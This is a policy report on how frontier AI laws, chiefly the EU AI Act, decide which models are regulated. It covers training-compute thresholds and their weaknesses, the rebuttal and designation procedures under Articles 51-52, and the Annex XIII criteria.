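# Identifying regulated frontier AI models without relying on training compute figures

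## What frontier AI laws must identify, and why they began with training compute

Frontier AI laws place extra duties on the developers of the most capable artificial intelligence models. Such duties appear in the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois statute. EU law requires developers to test these models, reduce the risks they find, guard the models against theft and report serious incidents. According to *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), the California and New York laws protect whistleblowers and require incident reports and transparency reports that contain risk assessments. Frontier AI laws are meant to address rare but very large harms, such as a biological or cyber attack carried out with a model's help.

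Very few models could contribute to anything of this kind. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, lists more than 3,700 models in its database, and these laws are meant to cover a few dozen of them at most. Each law therefore needs a rule for picking out those few, ideally before release, because testing and security come too late once anyone can download a model.

A rule of this sort can be overinclusive, covering harmless models and wasting developers' money and regulators' attention, or underinclusive, missing a dangerous model. The two errors trade off against each other. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early and influential proposal, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) accepted that any definition would probably be overinclusive, given how little anyone knows about what a new model can do.

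"Frontier" also has two possible meanings, which Toner and Fist distinguish in their write-up of workshops run by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Center for a New American Security. It can refer to models at or beyond the current state of the art, in which case a model drops out of the class as the field overtakes it. It can also refer to all models above a fixed level of riskiness, in which case the class grows every year. Toner and Fist thought the moving definition more workable. The choice of definition determines whether growth in the number of regulated models is a flaw in the rule.

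### Counting operations

Most of these laws start from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A compute threshold is a specific amount of training compute that a law sets as a cutoff.

FLOP measures the total number of operations, not the number per second. An Nvidia A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). At that rate, reaching 10^26 FLOP in a week would take more than half a million chips. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark (2024) estimated the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run on the newer H100, assuming that real training achieves 40% of the chip's usable speed. The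 run would take 34.7 million chip-hours, or roughly 20,000 chips for ten weeks, and cost $69 million at $2 per chip-hour. A 10^25 run would cost a tenth of that. Neither estimate includes salaries or failed experiments.

The thresholds now in force are 10^25 and 10^26 operations. In July 2023 Anderljung and colleagues offered 10^26 as an example of a simple rule. That October President Biden's Executive Order 14110 adopted the same number as a threshold for reporting to the federal government, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the 10^26 figure arbitrary, and certainly nobody had derived it from evidence that harm begins there. The order is no longer in force, but the California, New York and Illinois statutes use the same number. They define a frontier model as a foundation model (a large model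 that developers can adapt to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs to the class with extra duties, but lets the developer argue otherwise.

The two thresholds differ because they had different aims. When Heim and Koessler wrote in July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26, so the American threshold was meant for models that did not yet exist. The EU threshold already covered Inflection-2, whose developer had published its training compute, and, by most estimates, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

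### The case for compute

Frontier AI laws use training compute as a proxy for a model's capacity to cause serious harm because compute is easy to measure. Heim and Koessler connect the two through three correlations. First, models trained with more compute tend to have lower loss, meaning they make smaller errors when predicting data. This relationship is regular enough that researchers describe it with scaling laws. Second, models with lower loss tend to perform better on real tasks, though less smoothly, since some abilities seem to appear suddenly and performance on a few tasks has worsened with scale before improving again. Third, more capable models tend to pose greater risk, though the risk also depends a good deal on who wants to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. Because all three correlations are imperfect, Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy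 for risk".

Defenders of training compute argue that it has several advantages over other measures. It is a single number that a developer can easily calculate from the model's design and the amount of training data. It is also available early. A large run ties up tens of thousands of chips and many millions of dollars, so companies plan it carefully and know roughly how much compute it will use before training starts. Capability tests, by contrast, require a model to test, and user counts require a released product. Compute is also harder to game, because using less of it with a given algorithm produces a worse model, whereas a developer can deliberately make a model score low on a capability test. And because the cost of training rises with compute, a high threshold spares startups and universities without a special exemption.

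Heim and Koessler conclude from this that a compute threshold should serve as a first filter, with closer examination deciding what a developer must do. Much of the disagreement over compute depends on whether the threshold is treated as only a first filter. Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler reply that this misjudges the threshold's purpose. They have a point about false alarms, which the second stage can clear, but a model that should be regulated and falls below the threshold never reaches that stage unless the law provides another way in.

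### Why the count no longer suffices

Algorithms improve, so each year a developer needs fewer operations to reach a given level of capability. A threshold fixed at 10^25 operations therefore corresponds to a more capable model every year, which could justify lowering it. But Heim and Koessler point out that the same progress makes capability cheaper and so brings more small developers within reach of any given threshold, which is a reason to raise it. They advise regulators against using "effective compute", an adjusted figure that credits a model with the extra operations it would have needed under older algorithms. Calculating it requires choosing a measure of performance and the stage of a model's life at which to apply it, and there is no agreement on either.

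The link between training compute and capability weakened faster than expected. Training has two phases: a long pre-training on huge quantities of data, then post-training to make the resulting model useful. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that most language models used to get about a hundred times more pre-training than post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to get much more out of post-training by teaching models to reason at length before they answer. Epoch roughly estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pre-training tenfold and keep the same performance.

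OpenAI seems to have done something like this. Each earlier model in its GPT series used around a hundred times the compute of the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue that pattern. Epoch concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet beat it at many useful tasks, including coding. A compute threshold set between the two would have regulated the weaker model and exempted the stronger one. Epoch gives no figure that would show whether GPT-5 fell below either of the actual legal thresholds. It attributed the reversal to temporary causes, mainly a shortage of time and post-training data, and expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. If the old trend returned, models trained with more compute would again be more capable for a while, but legislators could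 no longer assume that this would always hold.

The same episode undercuts Heim and Koessler's advice that the law should count only pre-training compute. They gave this advice partly because fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) usually added about 1% to the total. That was reasonable in 2024, but post-training has since become too large to leave out. Under the EU's recital on the subject, the total covers everything meant to improve the model before deployment, including the generation of synthetic data (text or other material that a model produces for training). Epoch asks whether this means that, if a large model writes the training data for a small one, the small model's total includes the compute that trained the large one.

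Some of a model's capability comes from computation outside its own training run. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one and gains much of the older model's ability at low cost. Models can also gain capability during use, by working through a problem at length or making many attempts and keeping the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a system that samples repeatedly. These figures are illustrative, not measured, so the size of the gap remains uncertain. None of the compute thresholds that Ansari surveys attaches any duty to computation during use.

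### How many models cross the lines

Another complaint about compute thresholds, besides the models they may miss, is that they catch more models every year. As of mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models above 10^25 FLOP and 22 more that it could not rule out. That list omits GPT-5 and everything since. The first model Epoch placed above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. The two main projections for the years ahead are *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) and *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025).

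| Source | Line | By | Central projection | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | end of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | end of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | start of 2027 | about 30 | about 10–80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | 2030 | 235 | 61–528 |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% confidence intervals, while Epoch's run from a scenario where investment stalls to one where it booms. Both projections start from a database of notable models, which leaves out many smaller ones. Epoch counts a base model and its post-trained variants as one model, so the count would be higher under a law that treated each variant separately. But some of the models counted will never reach the European or American market.

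Whether this growth is a defect depends on which of the two meanings of "frontier" the law has adopted. If the aim is to watch the leading edge, 235 models is far too many, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the 10^26 threshold as always meant to rise so that it covered only a few systems. A threshold defined relative to the largest training run so far would rise automatically. Kumar and Manning find that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run would catch a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. If the aim is instead to control a fixed level of danger, a model does not become safe because a bigger one has appeared, so a long list may be correct, and the difficulty is then the regulator's workload.

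### Figures that developers do not publish

Epoch's counts rest almost entirely on its own estimates of training compute, a weakness that matters more for the law than the counts' age. Only one of the 33 models, Inflection-2, has a figure that Epoch took directly from the developer's announcement. Epoch rates nine of the 33 figures as high-precision, mostly where the developer had disclosed the model's size and the quantity of its training data. It rates fourteen as low-precision and ten as speculative, and gives no number for eight of those ten. The speculative group includes OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which were among the leading models of their day. *Data-Centric AI Governance* had already observed in 2024 that most well-known commercial models had no published FLOP count.

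Epoch estimates training compute from benchmark scores for many closed models. When it tested the method on models whose true figures it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That accuracy is respectable for research, but an error of that size can put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the EU threshold, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25, which is over it. The method is also somewhat circular, because it infers compute from measurements of capability, when compute was meant to be a proxy for capability because capability is hard to measure.

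Estimates for GPT-4.5 show how wide the uncertainty can be. Epoch's list gives it 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, below the American threshold. Epoch's article on GPT-5 uses an illustrative figure of around $200 million for GPT-4.5's pre-training, which at Clark's prices would buy nearly 3 × 10^26 FLOP, well above the threshold. The conversion is rough, and Epoch offered both numbers as estimates, but they lead to different answers about whether a model of that size legally counts as a frontier model.

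OpenAI presumably knows which is right. A compute rule can therefore be sound in principle but hard for anyone except the developer to apply, and a regulator that receives a figure has little to check it against.

### Four questions for any criterion

Alternatives to training compute include measured capability, a regulator's decision about an individual model, the cost of training, the number of users, the developer's revenue and whether the model was derived from another model. Four questions can be used to compare them.

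Criteria for identifying regulated models differ in how directly they measure a model's capacity to do harm. Training compute is an indirect measure, linked to that capacity by a chain of three correlations. A more direct criterion is better only if someone can measure it.

The duties that a law can attach to a model depend on when the facts that identify it as regulated become known. A fact available before training can trigger security measures during the run, but one that emerges a year after release can trigger only duties that still make sense by then.

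Evidence of training compute comes first from the developer, but Heim and Koessler note that the company renting out the chips can also confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model or its data. For some other criteria, there is no second party that can confirm the developer's evidence in this way.

A test for identifying regulated models should be judged partly by how a developer could evade it and what the developer would have to give up to do so. Toner and Fist compare compute thresholds to the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led many customers to split large payments into small ones. They expected a compute threshold that triggered heavy duties to encourage equally creative accounting. Evasion matters less when the developer must give up something it wants, as cutting compute once reliably required.

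## High-impact capabilities as the EU's legal standard

The legal test in the EU's AI Act is capability, although people usually describe the Act as a law with a compute threshold. Crossing that threshold of 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that a model meets the test.

In the European Commission's online text of *Article 51*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, a model can join the regulated class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models) in two ways. Under Article 51(1)(a), a general-purpose AI model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", which must be evaluated with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks (standard tests that allow comparison between models). Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, can designate an individual model.

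Under Article 3(64), a model has high-impact capabilities if it is at least as capable as "the most advanced" general-purpose models, judged by the capabilities "recorded" in them. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as a risk that is specific to such capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to, for example, public health, security or fundamental rights. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the companies that build on the model.

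Compute enters only in Article 51(2), and the reasoning runs as follows:

1. If a model's training took more than 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities.
2. A model with high-impact capabilities is a systemic-risk model.
3. The model is therefore a systemic-risk model, unless its provider (the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market) shows otherwise.

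This is a rebuttable presumption, meaning that the law automatically draws a conclusion from one fact but lets the affected party disprove it. In Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the legislators called compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and described the threshold as an initial one.

Read literally, Article 51 also covers a model that stays under the compute threshold but is as capable as the most advanced models. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 operations and gets much of the model's ability from training data that a stronger model wrote. According to the European Commission's answers to frequently asked questions, the developer need not count the compute that trained the stronger model, which settles for now the question Epoch AI raised about synthetic data. If the new model matches the most advanced models, it still satisfies Article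 51(1)(a), and the Act requires its provider to notify the Commission. In the same answers, however, the Commission says it does not expect providers of models below 10^25 operations to notify it or carry out the safety duties unless it has designated their model.

That reading is convenient for everyone, since a small developer would otherwise have to compare its model with the world's best to know whether the law applied. It also means that a model above the threshold can be removed from the class on the basis of its capabilities, but a model below the threshold can be added on that basis only if the Commission decides to do so.

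### Notifying the Commission and contesting the result

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the capability condition or it becomes known that the model will meet it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the provider estimates the total compute before starting a large pre-training run. If the estimate exceeds 10^25, the two-week period begins, so the provider may have to notify the Commission well before the model exists. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep track of its compute during training and after release, because the Commission treats all later development by the same provider as part of the same model. Further post-training could therefore push a released model over the threshold.

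The notification can be short. It contains the compute estimate, to two significant figures, and a description of how the provider arrived at it. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the provider.

Article 52(2) allows the provider to send arguments with the notification. They must be "sufficiently substantiated" and demonstrate that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. The Commission accepts two lines of argument in its guidelines. A provider can challenge the presumption directly by denying that its model has high-impact capabilities, or it can concede the capabilities and deny that they create a systemic risk.

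The concession looks hard to use. A provider cannot rely on its safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, because the Commission regards these as ways of managing a systemic risk that still exists. The provider would have to show that the model presents no systemic risk even without them. The guidelines give no example of an argument that would show this for a model as capable as the most advanced ones.

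Denying the capabilities is more promising, and here the guidelines are specific about evidence. The provider should supply what it knows about the model's achieved or expected capabilities, including benchmark results. If the model does not exist yet, forecasts will do, for example from a scaling analysis, in which the developer trains smaller models and extrapolates from their scores. The Commission also "strongly" advises providers to include other facts that bear on capability:

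- the model's architecture and number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets);
- the number of training examples, the methods for selecting and processing them, and the training techniques;
- the kinds of input and output, the tools the model will use, and how much text it can handle at once.

The provider bears the burden of proof. Its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, so evenly balanced evidence would presumably fail. The Commission considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, its benchmark scores, and anything else that affects capability.

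Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must show the provider a draft decision, hear its reply and give it access to the file. A rejection confirms that the model belongs to the class, and the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. Sending arguments does not suspend the duties, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer, so even a provider with an excellent case has to comply while it waits.

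If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the underlying facts change substantially, or if it learns that the decision rested on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission can then reverse its decision, and it can still designate the model later.

### Which models are "the most advanced"?

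This procedure depends on comparing a model with "the most advanced" models, but Article 3(64) uses the plural "models" without specifying how many. The number would matter even if everyone agreed on a single scale of capability. Suppose the best three models score 90, 88 and 87, five more score between 80 and 84, and a dozen score around 70. If "the most advanced" means the best model alone, a model needs 90 to match it, and only one qualifies. If it means the top three, and matching the weakest of them is enough, three qualify. With a comparison group of eight, the threshold falls to 80. The Commission's guidelines equate having high-impact capabilities with being "amongst the most advanced models", which does not specify the group's size either.

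*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, leaves the choice of reference model (the existing model whose score sets the threshold) to the enforcement authority. It treats the choice as a matter of law, policy and risk, which better testing would not settle.

The word "recorded" suggests that the comparison uses capabilities that someone has measured, though the definition leaves open whose measurements count. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer with a much stronger unreleased prototype would therefore probably not raise the standard for other developers.

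It is also unclear whether a model can leave the class as it ages. The Commission expects the level of capability that counts as high-impact to change over time. A model that led the field in 2025 may be ordinary by 2028, and under the definition alone, it should then leave the class. But the procedure has no clear way for this to happen. A provider presents its arguments with the notification, and only providers of designated models have the right under Article 52(5) to request a reassessment after six months. The compute total that triggered the presumption never falls. The Commission has said that it may consider information that arrives after the notification and may set conditions for a future reassessment, but providers have no right to either.

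Two equally capable models could be classified differently because their providers notified the Commission at different times. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* cites an estimate by the Austrian regulator RTR that training Meta's Llama 3 405B, released in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Providers of models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If Meta waited until then to notify, the Commission would compare the model with the leading models at that time, and Meta could truthfully say that a three-year-old model was not among them. A company that had notified an equally capable model in 2025, and had failed to persuade the Commission, would have no comparable opportunity to make that argument.

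A model that can do nothing outside one field is not a general-purpose model, so these rules do not apply to it, however dangerous it is. A general-purpose model that scores poorly overall but matches the best models in virology is harder to classify, because Article 3(64) refers to "capabilities" without specifying whether a model must match the best models overall or in a single field.

The purpose of the law supports the single-field reading, because one dangerous skill is enough to threaten public health. Taken literally, though, that reading would also cover an otherwise weak model that matched the leading models at translating poetry, so it needs a list of relevant fields, which the definition lacks. Recital 111 supports the overall reading, since it calls for thresholds and benchmarks that strongly predict generality as well as capability and risk. Hobbhahn and colleagues also propose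 a measure of general capability. The overall reading seems more likely to prevail. The virology model would then have to be designated individually unless its training compute exceeded 10^25 floating-point operations.

### A relative standard for an absolute danger

The harms listed in Article 3(65) do not depend on how a model ranks against others. Suppose that in 2026 only the best models can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen. By 2028 the best models are far more capable, and thirty smaller developers each offer a model as good as the best of 2026. Each of these thirty models could help cause the same outbreak, but none is among the most advanced, so on a strictly relative reading none has high-impact capabilities. Because the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to high-impact capabilities, the danger from these models is no longer a systemic risk in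 the legal sense, although it is as large as it was. Conversely, if even the best models were harmless, they would still have high-impact capabilities on this reading, and their providers would have to argue that the models pose no systemic risk.

A defender of the relative standard can answer that new dangers tend to appear first in the most capable models, where nobody yet knows what to look for and regulators learn the most from testing. By the time thirty developers have an ability, governments have had two years to prepare for it, and one more model with it may add little risk. A ranking also keeps the list of regulated models short, which the fixed compute threshold does not. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would exceed that threshold in the coming months, and that experts and EU governments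 had urged an update.

This is a good guide to where a regulator should look first, but a less convincing reason to release older or smaller models from their duties. How much risk one more model adds depends on what protected the earlier ones. If the most capable models of 2026 refuse to help with pathogens and their developers guard them against theft, an equally capable model with no safeguards adds a lot of risk. The relative standard works in this case only if society's defences improve as fast as the threshold rises, or if another rule covers the models that fall below it.

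For now the compute presumption partly fills that role, more or less by accident. The 10^25 threshold does not rise as the field advances, so any of the thirty developers that exceeded it would still have to notify the Commission and make a case. But as algorithms improve, fewer developers would need that much compute. The Commission also has some room for interpretation. It expects the required level of capability to change "as capabilities increase and risks evolve", and a level based on risk would not have to rise in step with the most advanced models.

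### A rebuttal worked through

A developer might plan a model with 200 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training data. The usual rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token, which gives 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the threshold. The developer expects the model to score 60% on a difficult science benchmark where the leading models score 90%, and to trail by similar margins elsewhere.

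The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of making the estimate, and must send its arguments at the same time if it wants to contest the classification. Because the model does not exist yet, those arguments depend on forecasts. The developer would report the scores of several smaller models built in the same way, show the curve it fitted to them, and state how far the final model could depart from that curve. It would compare the forecast with the leading models' current results on the same tests, run under the same conditions. It should also explain why so much compute will produce such a modest model, for instance because much of the data is repetitive or the architecture is old. Without an explanation, the low forecast might just reflect a poor choice of tests.

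The model's compute figure should not count heavily against it. It is only twice the threshold, and Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok-3 had already passed 10^26 FLOP in early 2025. The benchmark scores matter more. Trailing the leading models by thirty points on one benchmark would probably not be enough to show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities if it came close to them on others.

Suppose the developer sends the forecasts but leaves out the details of training. The notification could still be valid, because the guidelines only advise including those details. But the Commission could not recalculate the compute from the number of parameters and tokens, so it could not tell 2 × 10^25 from 6 × 10^25, even though how far the compute exceeds the threshold is one of the factors it considers. It also could not judge whether the smaller models resembled the planned one. If the smaller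 models were trained on worse data, the curve would underestimate the planned model's score.

Post-training creates the largest gap. Newer post-training techniques can replace much of a model's pre-training, so a forecast that covered only pre-training might be accurate and still badly understate the finished model's capabilities. The Commission would need the developer's post-training plans to notice this.

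The burden of proof helps the Commission, because it can reject a case it cannot check. This protects it against omissions it notices, but less well against a plausible file that leaves out one important fact. Once the model exists, the Commission can compare the forecast with actual results. Llama 3 405B would be easier to assess this way because anyone can download and test it, while the first results for a closed model come from the provider.

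The presumption also has no practical effect on a developer that reports nothing. A company that estimates its training compute at 9 × 10^24 FLOP sends no notification and bears no burden of proof. If the true figure is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the Commission has to find this out itself.

No rebuttal under Article 52(2), successful or not, appears to be public. The European Commission has published instructions for submitting rebuttals, but Article 52 does not require it to publish providers' arguments or its decisions on them. It must publish a list of systemic-risk models, subject to trade-secret protection. A model whose rebuttal was accepted would be missing from that list, but outsiders would notice only if they already knew that the model had exceeded 10^25. Enforcement is also very new. The Commission's powers over providers took effect on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests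 for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of those requests concerned the safety and security of models, and the Commission has not named the companies that received them.

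## Designation of individual models by the European Commission

The European Commission can add an individual model to the regulated class by designating it, even if the model was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. This power matters most for a model like the one trained with 8 × 10^24 operations on text that a stronger model wrote. Such a model may match the best in the world, but under the Commission's interpretation, its provider has none of the extra duties until the Commission designates it.

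Article 51(1)(b) lets the Commission designate a model if it finds that the model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those in Article 51(1)(a), the provision on high-impact capabilities. The Commission must consider the seven criteria in the Act's Annex XIII. The wording is awkward because Article 51(1)(a) mentions capabilities but no impact. Recital 111, in the European Commission's online text, suggests the legislators meant that a model presents systemic risk if it has either high-impact capabilities or a significant impact on the EU market "due to its reach", which is how widely people use it.

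The Commission can apparently designate a popular model even if its capabilities are ordinary. But the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to high-impact capabilities, which such a model lacks. If the Commission designated a model for its popularity alone, the provider could reasonably argue that the Commission had exceeded its powers.

Designation also shifts the burden of proof to the Commission. While a provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold has to argue that it should be exempt from the class, the Commission has to justify designating a model below the threshold, often one whose developer has published very little.

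### From an alert to a decision

Under Article 52(4), the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from a panel of scientific advisers. Article 52(1) also allows it to designate a systemic-risk model that the provider failed to report. *Recital 113*, which explains this power in the Act and is reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also mentions models not previously known to meet the requirements.

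The European Commission (2025) set the panel's size at 60 members in its call for applications, after consulting the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. At least four-fifths of the experts must be nationals of EU or closely associated European countries. According to the European Commission's page on the panel, members serve in a personal capacity for renewable terms of 24 months. Most work in academia, and their fields include capability testing, cyber offence and the measurement of compute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Markus Anderljung, first author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, is a member.

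Members of the panel can decide to prepare an alert at any time, according to Springlex's *Article 7 Performance of tasks and preparation of documents*, an unofficial copy of part of the regulation that governs the panel. Issuing an alert should require at least a simple majority, according to Recital 10 of the same regulation on the official legal database EUR-Lex, because an alert can have serious consequences for the provider. If all 60 members count towards the majority, an alert needs 31 votes, and abstaining has the same effect as voting against it.

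The European Commission's *Article 90* page gives two grounds for an alert. The panel must have reason to suspect either that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the conditions in Article 51. The alert must give reasons and contain at least:

- a point of contact at the provider;
- the relevant facts and the panel's reasons for raising the alert;
- any other information the panel considers relevant, including what it has gathered on its own initiative.

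Suspicion is a low standard, which suits people who have no access to the developer's files. If a panel member tested a small, newly released model and found that it answered virology questions as well as the leading models do, the panel could issue an alert on those results without knowing anything about the model's training. The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, would then inform the Board, and the Commission could use its powers to investigate or decide to do nothing.

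Articles 52 and 90 are slightly inconsistent. Article 90 allows alerts on two grounds: that a model poses a concrete risk, or that it meets the conditions in Article 51. Article 52(4) refers only to the first, although the second is the one about classification. This is probably a drafting error, since Article 51(1)(b) mentions alerts without that limit. It should make little practical difference, because the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative after either kind of alert.

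Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision and no method beyond the list of criteria. The law firm Paul, Weiss observed in *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* (2025) that the Commission's guidelines offered helpful indications but no exhaustive list or methodology for determining systemic risk.

A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designated model, but no sooner than six months after the decision. Under Article 52(5), the request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The provider might show that rival models have moved far ahead or that most of its users have left. It cannot use the request to reargue the original evidence, so a provider that thinks the Commission was wrong from the start would have to go to the EU courts.

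If the Commission designated a model on 1 March 2027, the provider could first request a reassessment on 1 September. If the Commission reassessed the model and confirmed the designation on 1 December, the provider could not make another request until 1 June 2028. The Commission must take each request into account but may decline to reassess. Article 52(5) mentions only designations under Article 52(4). Read literally, it does not let a provider request reassessment if the Commission designated its model under Article 52(1) because the provider had failed to notify.

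The Commission does not appear to have announced any designation under the AI Act or published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52(6) requires. Its page on Article 52 links to the guidelines but not to a list. Its page on the scientific panel, updated in November 2026, mentions no alert, although it records a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which people lost control of models.

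Little can be inferred about designations from the missing list, because the list must also include models that entered the class through the compute presumption. Providers have had to notify the Commission of such models since August 2025. Epoch AI has counted dozens of models above the threshold. Even after excluding those that never reached the EU market and older ones whose providers still have time to comply, a complete list would probably include some models even if the Commission had designated none.

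### What outsiders can check

Annex XIII, in the 2024 text published by the Council of the European Union, lists seven criteria that the Commission "shall take into account". Under Recital 111, the Commission should make an "overall assessment" of them. No criterion has a fixed weight, and a model does not have to meet a minimum number of them. The Commission can amend the list through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

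How much an outsider can check depends partly on whether the model is closed, meaning people can use it only through a company's service, or open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters.

| Annex XIII criterion | Who knows it for a closed model | Who knows it for an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | The developer and perhaps companies that build on the model | Anyone |
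| (b) Quality or size of the training data | The developer | The developer |
| (c) Training compute, or a combination of cost, time and energy | The developer and, in part, any company that rented out the chips | The same |
| (d) Kinds of input and output | Anyone | Anyone |
| (e) Benchmark results, autonomy and tools | Anyone with access can test | Anyone can test |
| (f) Impact through reach, including business users in the EU | Companies that offer the model | Each host, for its own customers |
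| (g) Registered end-users | Companies that offer the model | Each host, for its own users |

The number of parameters (a) is a rough measure of a model's size. Providers of closed models usually keep it secret from the public, but Annex XII requires providers to give companies that integrate their model into products a description that includes its architecture and number of parameters. These companies may therefore know the figure.

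The training data (b) is harder to check, since even an open-weight model does not contain a readable record of that data. Providers must publish a summary of the training content, but Mondaq reports that in August 2026 the AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries. Annex XIII lists tokens as a possible measure of a data set's size but includes no measure of its quality. Quality may matter more than size here, because a small amount of data written by a stronger model can be very effective.

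The Commission can consider training compute (c) even when it is below 10^25 operations, so it has stronger grounds for designating a model just under that threshold than one far below it. To estimate the compute used for an open-weight model, an outsider who knows the number of parameters still needs the number of training tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with 100 billion parameters takes 6 × 10^24 operations to train on 10 trillion tokens. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. Under the annex, a combination of cost, training time and energy use can substitute for a count of operations, but developers often withhold those figures as well.

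The Commission can learn more than the public about how closed models measure up on these three criteria. Under Annex XI, providers of closed models must document the number of parameters and data points, the compute, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption, as appropriate to the model's size and risk. This duty also applies below the compute threshold, so the Commission can request documentation that should already exist. The Act exempts providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its parameters public, unless the model has systemic risk. Documentation for an exempt model may therefore not exist until after the Commission designates it. In either case, the Commission first needs a reason to examine a particular model, and that reason will usually have to come from information available outside the company.

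A model's inputs and outputs (d) are easy to observe, since anyone can read the documentation or try the product. The annex specifically mentions biological sequences, so a general-purpose model that also reads and writes DNA sequences would deserve a closer look even if its overall scores were mediocre. The criterion also refers to "state of the art thresholds" for each kind of input and output. Without numbers for those thresholds, the Commission can use the criterion to choose which models to examine, but not to settle whether a model qualifies.

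Outsiders have their best chance to contribute on performance and autonomy (e). The criterion covers benchmarks and other evaluations, the number of tasks a model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how independently it works and which tools it can use. In its answers to frequently asked questions, the European Commission states that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation. This could matter for agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, although the Commission calls its views on agents preliminary. Outsiders can measure all this only after a company has released the model.

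The Commission may designate a model late because, according to Recital 111, people may understand a model's full capabilities better after its release. Late designation can still lead to better testing and protection of a closed model, since the provider still controls it. But if people have already downloaded an open-weight model, a duty to guard its parameters comes too late.

The Commission most needs this power for models that will tend to look harmless on the first three criteria. A small model trained on the outputs of a large one has few parameters, a modest data set and low training compute. The Commission would therefore have to base its designation mainly on the model's test results, unless it relied on the model's reach.

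### Measuring reach

Criterion (f) is whether a model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach. The law presumes this impact once the model is available to 10,000 or more registered business users based in the EU. Criterion (g) is the number of registered end-users, for which the law sets no threshold.

The presumption about reach has a weaker effect than the one about compute, which puts a model in the regulated class unless the provider rebuts it. A model with ten thousand business users is presumed to meet only one of the seven criteria, and the Commission still has to decide whether to designate it. But if reach can be sufficient by itself, as Recital 111 states, that criterion may provide most of the grounds for designation.

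The presumption is also easy to trigger, because the annex counts businesses to which the model has been made available, whether or not they use it. On a literal reading, a small model would meet the presumption as soon as a cloud company with 15,000 registered business customers in the EU added it to its catalogue, even if only 40 of them ever tried it. The presumption can also miss a widely used open-weight model, because 50,000 businesses might download it and run it on their own machines without registering with anyone.

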